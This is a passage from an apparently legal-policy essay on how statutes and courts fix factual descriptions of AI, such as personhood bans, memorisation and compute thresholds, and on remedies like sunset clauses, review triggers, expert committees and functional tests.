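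The comparison is weaker than it looks because Congress also cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget that year, the amount it had been spending on firearm research. The agency was responding to that cut as well as to the wording. Rost acknowledges that the state bills remove no money, and researchers who study AI consciousness work mostly at companies and universities that these states don't fund. His narrower worry is more plausible. A state regulator or hospital ethics board that has to consider the inner states of an AI system could treat the statute as settling the question.

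### Classifying by purpose

The strongest objection to worrying about this is that law classifies things for practical purposes and need not wait for scientists. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff statute because people serve them with dinner, not as dessert. The Court knew that botanists call them fruits, and no botanical discovery could have changed the result.

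The objection holds for much of the law on AI. Congress could reserve copyright for human authors without a theory of mind. EU legislators made software a product to decide who should pay for injuries, and Tennessee made a similar policy choice when it excluded machines from the word "person." Rulings and statutes of this kind can be unwise, but they can't become false, because they don't make factual claims about AI.

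Classifying by purpose still has side effects. The US aviation regulator decided that drones were "aircraft", which severely limited their use for deliveries. Calo reports a student's remark that the regulator would have had no power over drones if it had compared them to carrier pigeons.

The objection fails when lawmakers give a factual reason for the classification. The Hamburg authority based its view of stored models on a claim about tokens, not on policy, so if the claim is wrong, its conclusion needs a new justification. Sometimes the legal test is itself factual, such as how long data stays in memory or how likely a model is to reveal someone's birthday. A law's purpose can also remain relevant after the measure chosen to serve it becomes outdated, as could happen with the compute thresholds.

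Nor does the objection rescue Ohio's declaration, because the bill's liability clauses serve its purpose without it.

### Remedies

Under a sunset clause, a law expires unless legislators renew it. Rost suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have had a ten-year limit, as some federal surveillance laws do. Renewal requires a vote, but Congress has repeatedly renewed surveillance powers, so a vote doesn't guarantee that legislators will reconsider the law. The clause should cover only the part of a statute that may go out of date. Ohio's declaration could expire without requiring other changes, but if its liability clauses expired too, injured people could lose protection because legislators missed a deadline.

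**Review triggers.** Rost also proposes requiring legislators to review a ban on AI personhood if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the understanding of AI minds had materially changed. This would spare legislators pointless reviews, but someone would have to request and pay for the assessment, and the meaning of "materially" would be open to dispute. California's review of its compute threshold is simpler because it happens every year, whether or not anyone reports a breakthrough, but it produces only recommendations.

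Rost's model for a standing committee is the United Kingdom's committee on animal sentience. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 created the committee and also specifies which animals qualify, though Rost presents the committee as an alternative to legislating on species. The Act covers vertebrates other than humans, along with octopuses, crabs, lobsters and their relatives, and ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation. The committee reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare in making policy, and the government must respond to Parliament within three months.

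The combination is useful for AI because a government could extend a list without passing a new act, and a committee could embarrass it into doing so. But the evidence would be harder to judge. Scientists can study whether a crab guards a wound or gives up food to avoid a shock, whereas a chatbot's reports of pain are a poor guide to whether it feels any.

Courts and regulators can avoid fixed descriptions by using a functional test, which asks what a model does. Lemley and Cooper's test for copies and the European Board's test for personal data both work this way, and neither needs amending when researchers find a better extraction method. But functional tests make outcomes less certain, as the history of *MAI* shows. Perzanowski criticizes *MAI* but concedes that it was clear and predictable, whereas *Cartoon Network* was truer to the statute but gave later courts little guidance. A developer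 deciding whether to publish a model's weights would find a functional test harder to plan around than a fixed description, unless courts or regulators also specified which extraction methods count.

Federal judges can appoint their own neutral experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, though they seldom do. An expert appointed in *MAI* could have testified about how long a program stays in memory, a point on which Peak gave the judges no facts. Neutral experts are most valuable in cases like this, where neither party has a reason to test a premise that later courts will repeat. They are hard to find because many of the people who know the most about language models work for the companies in the lawsuits or hope to. An appointed expert also can't help a judge who is ruling on a motion to dismiss.

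Hathaway suggests that courts should consider relaxing *stare decisis*, the practice of following precedent, where path dependence is especially harmful. American judges already have most of the freedom they need to reconsider technical premises, because one court's findings of fact don't bind another court in a case between different parties. The judge who copied the "word guessers" passage could have asked for evidence instead.

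The easiest safeguard is to tie the description to a date. The US Copyright Office did this with its conclusion about prompts, so an artist with a newer image editor can challenge it without showing that the Office was wrong. A judge who finds that a model contains no copy of a novel could likewise name the model, the extraction methods the parties tried and the year.
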